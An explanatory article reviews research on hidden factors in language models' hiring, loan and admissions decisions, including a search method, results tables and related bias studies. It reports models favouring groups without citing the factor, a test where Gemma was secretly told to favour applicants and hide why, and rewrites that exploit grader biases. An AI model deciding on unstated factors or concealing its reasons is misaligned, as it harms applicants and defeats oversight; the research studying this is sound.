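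The program first sorts the applications into ten groups with similar content and takes three from each. It gives these 30 applications to OpenAI's o3 model, which proposes factors that might affect a decision. The program does not give o3 any decisions, so o3 cannot pick a pattern that happens to appear in them. For each factor, o3 also writes instructions for adding it to an application, removing it and recognising it in an explanation.

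A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, follows these instructions to write two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. A third, GPT-5.2, checks a sample of up to 100 pairs per factor for other changes that could affect the decision. The program drops the factor unless at least 75% of the sampled pairs have no such changes. The model under test then writes its reasoning and a decision for each version, and GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning cites the factor.

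A factor counts as unstated if it meets two conditions. Let D⁺ be the set of applications that the model accepts only with the factor, and D⁻ the set that it accepts only without the factor.

- The model's decisions depend on the factor: D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test.
- The model rarely cites the factor: it appears as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs in D⁺ and D⁻ combined.

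Suppose o3 proposes volunteering on a lifeboat as a factor in loan decisions, and the program tests 2,000 applications with and without a sentence about it. The model approves both versions of 1,100 applications and rejects both versions of 780. It approves 80 only with the sentence and 40 only without it. McNemar's test gives (80 − 40)² ÷ (80 + 40) = 13.3, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.026% of the time. The sentence increases approvals by a net 40 out of 2,000, or 2 percentage points.

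The program applies a Bonferroni correction, so the threshold gets stricter as it tests more factors. The lifeboat result would pass if the program tested 100 factors, where the threshold is 0.05%, but fail if it tested 250, where the threshold is 0.02%. The actual study tested between 30 and 190 factors for each model.

The program then reads the explanations only for the 120 pairs in which the decision changed. If the lifeboat appears as a reason in 18 of these pairs (15%), volunteering is an unstated factor. If it appears in 48 (40%), the program discards the factor, because someone monitoring the explanations could have noticed it.

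To save money, the program starts with 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. Repeated checking makes it more likely that a significant result will occur by chance, so the program requires much stronger evidence at the early stages than at the end. It also stops testing a factor once the probability of a significant result falls below 1%. Together these rules save about a third of the calls to the model.

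The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but moving it would change few results. Models tended to cite a factor either in most of the changed decisions or in hardly any, and only 8% of cases had a citation rate between 20% and 40%.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The job applications used the résumé data from Karvonen and Marks, while the loan and university applications were invented. The search produced 52 findings of an unstated factor, some of them different versions of the same factor. These are the main ones:

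| Decision | What the models favoured | Models affected | Size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
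| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender difference favoured women, and every racial or ethnic difference favoured the minority. The hiring gaps were smaller than those in the earlier study's tests with Meta's details, probably because the models had to reason before deciding. The program also found factors that a test of protected groups would have missed. For example, QwQ-32B rejected an applicant for an IT job at Meta for lacking direct IT experience, but accepted the same applicant when the résumé also listed fluent Spanish, even though the job did not require a second language.

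The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Arcuschin and colleagues describe them as lower bounds because the strict threshold removes borderline findings. That is a good reason to think the list is incomplete, but the size of each listed effect may be overestimated, since a small true effect passes a strict threshold mainly when chance has made it look larger. A third of the published confidence intervals include zero. This is less serious than it looks, because the method behind those intervals treats the two versions of an application as separate samples, while McNemar's test uses the pairing and is therefore more sensitive.

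The largest effects in the study came from factors stated in the explanations. One model accepted candidates 20 points more often when they lived in the target city, and always cited the location in its explanations. Willingness to learn had an effect of 18 points and also appeared in every explanation. The program removes stated factors like these, and the unstated factors that remain have smaller effects.

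### Religion and ethnicity in Claude's loan decisions

In the loan test, one added sentence stated the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs in which the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, Claude judged the applicant's debts too high for the loan in one version but outweighed by a good credit record in the other.

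The rate of 12.4% is hard to interpret because some decisions would have changed without any difference in religion. Each version of an application received only one answer, at a setting that allows random variation. The published effect and p-value imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the random changes were evenly split between the two directions, religion accounts for the excess of about 90. If Claude had cited religion in all 90 of those cases and no others, the rate would have been about 26%, still below the 30% threshold. A factor can therefore count as unstated under this rule even when the model acknowledges it every time it changes the decision.

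The finding still holds in this case. A rate of 12.4% is about 44 pairs, so at least half of the excess occurred without any mention of religion.

Claude's treatment of ethnicity was less ambiguous, with an effect of 6.0 points and a citation rate of 1.7%. One application came from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor, suggested possible fraud and rejected the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan.

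This example also shows the weakness of invented data. Few janitors earn that much, so a loan officer would have reason to be suspicious. Real applications might contain fewer contradictions for a model to overlook or react to, and the effect could be smaller or larger.

### A model that mentions more

Grok 4.1 Fast had no unstated factors in university admissions and fewer than most models elsewhere, but this does not make it the fairest of the seven. It cited one factor concerning race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It inferred applicants' ethnicity from their surnames and wrote that the applicants would add diversity, although its prompt did not include an instruction to consider diversity. The program removed such factors because Grok had stated them.

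The program also counts a factor as cited when a model mentions it only to dismiss it. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes called an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background affected the decision anyway, this explanation would be more misleading than silence, but the program would discard the factor. A short list of unstated factors therefore means that the explanations are informative about what the model considered, but it is weak evidence of how fairly the model decided.

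Training a model to reason at length did not make its explanations more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a standard model built from the same base. On loans, each cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions and left three unstated. Earlier work had found that reasoning models disclosed artificial hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, much more often than standard models. Such hints are easy to notice and report, whereas an association with a name or a writing style may never appear in the written reasoning.

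### How far to trust the findings

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the program by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The program detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time. It also correctly discarded all 40 biases that the model had been told to state openly. A model following a secret rule probably has a stronger and more consistent bias than one that picked up an association in training, so this success rate may not apply to weaker biases.

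In five searches of Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the program found a gender bias every time, effects of English proficiency and formal writing four times, and an ethnic bias twice. No search contradicted another, but a single search can miss a real factor, so an organisation that wants a reasonably complete list would need several.

The rewritten applications are a greater concern, because adding or removing a factor can change something else. The check for clean pairs removed 42% of the proposed factors, including 167 of 257 in hiring. Résumé length failed, for instance, because the shorter versions lost achievements as well as words. School prestige failed because some versions replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college.

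Some of the pairs that passed may differ in more than the factor being tested. In one test of formal writing, the casual applicant wanted $73,937 to "take a nice vacation" and have a great time, while the formal applicant called the vacation "much-needed". That phrase is more formal, but it also gives a reason for the trip. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version as poor financial planning and approved the formal one. The evidence that writing style affects loan decisions is therefore weaker than the evidence for names and pronouns, which the program can swap without changing the rest of the text.

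The program also tests only the factors o3 proposes after reading 30 applications. It could miss a factor that is rare, that an expert would suggest but o3 doesn't, or that affects decisions only in combination with another. People can add their own suggestions to the list, and a bank would have good reason to, since its staff know which features of an application are proxies for something else.

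Even a sound finding that an unstated factor affected a decision does not show that the model concealed it. The model could omit the factor because it has learned to avoid a sensitive subject, or because the process that writes the explanation has no access to it. The factor is also not always improper, since an employer might value an IT worker's ability to speak Spanish.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar program that searches for biases in models that grade text. It starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A stronger model rewrites wrong answers to exploit these biases, and when the grading model chooses a wrong answer, it explains why. The stronger model uses these explanations to propose new biases, then tests them on a separate set of questions with objectively correct answers. The search found between 14 and 48 biases in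 each of seven small models, including a preference for novel information. On average, rewriting wrong answers to exploit the biases raised the graders' error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

Lai and colleagues accept a bias if it raises the error rate at all, without testing whether the increase is due to chance, so some of the biases on their lists may not be real. Their method also relies on the grader's explanations for ideas about which biases to test, so it is probably better at finding biases that show up when a model justifies a mistake than biases that leave no trace in its reasoning.

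### Which groups gain in other tests

Not every model favours women and minorities. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points found in an earlier field experiment with human recruiters at large American companies.

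None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of models first overshot and then improved. That fits the three OpenAI models they tested, but the evidence for the older bias towards white names comes from a single model, and they did not test the effect of training.

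Their prompt was also close to the simple hiring test. It gave the company's name, job title and location, but no description of the company, no limit on the number of interviews and no request for reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini's null result under those conditions is encouraging, but several models in the earlier study had near-zero gaps until the prompt became more realistic.

Bias also depends on the location and the groups compared. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés for Singapore, leaving out names but adding details that hinted at gender and one of four ethnicities. Models could often infer both, and they favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for explanations sometimes appeared to increase the bias, whereas brief reasoning had reduced it in the test with Meta's details. An employer in Singapore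 relying on the American results would expect the wrong group to benefit, and removing names would not solve the problem.

### From test prompts to hiring and lending systems

None of these experiments tested an employer's or a bank's own system. Karvonen and Marks note that their prompts lacked a detailed job description, which a real screening system would normally include. A company may use a model only to summarise or rank applications and leave the decision to a recruiter, who could correct a biased recommendation or add a bias of their own. The effect of a few points' difference would then depend on how close an applicant was to the cut-off and how much the recruiter relied on the model's recommendation.

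Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true. Recent language models tended to favour two of these three groups in the American tests, so those tests do not support the claims. They do not refute them either, because a product may use a different kind of model, follow different instructions and draw on data from an employer's past decisions.

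For lending, Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study of credit markets in which machine-learning models predicted more accurately than older methods but could widen disparities between racial groups. These were statistical models, not language models, and they produced no written reasoning to check. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. An audit that compares acceptance rates for men and women could detect a large gap, but it would not measure the effect of writing style or fluent Spanish unless someone had thought to include them.
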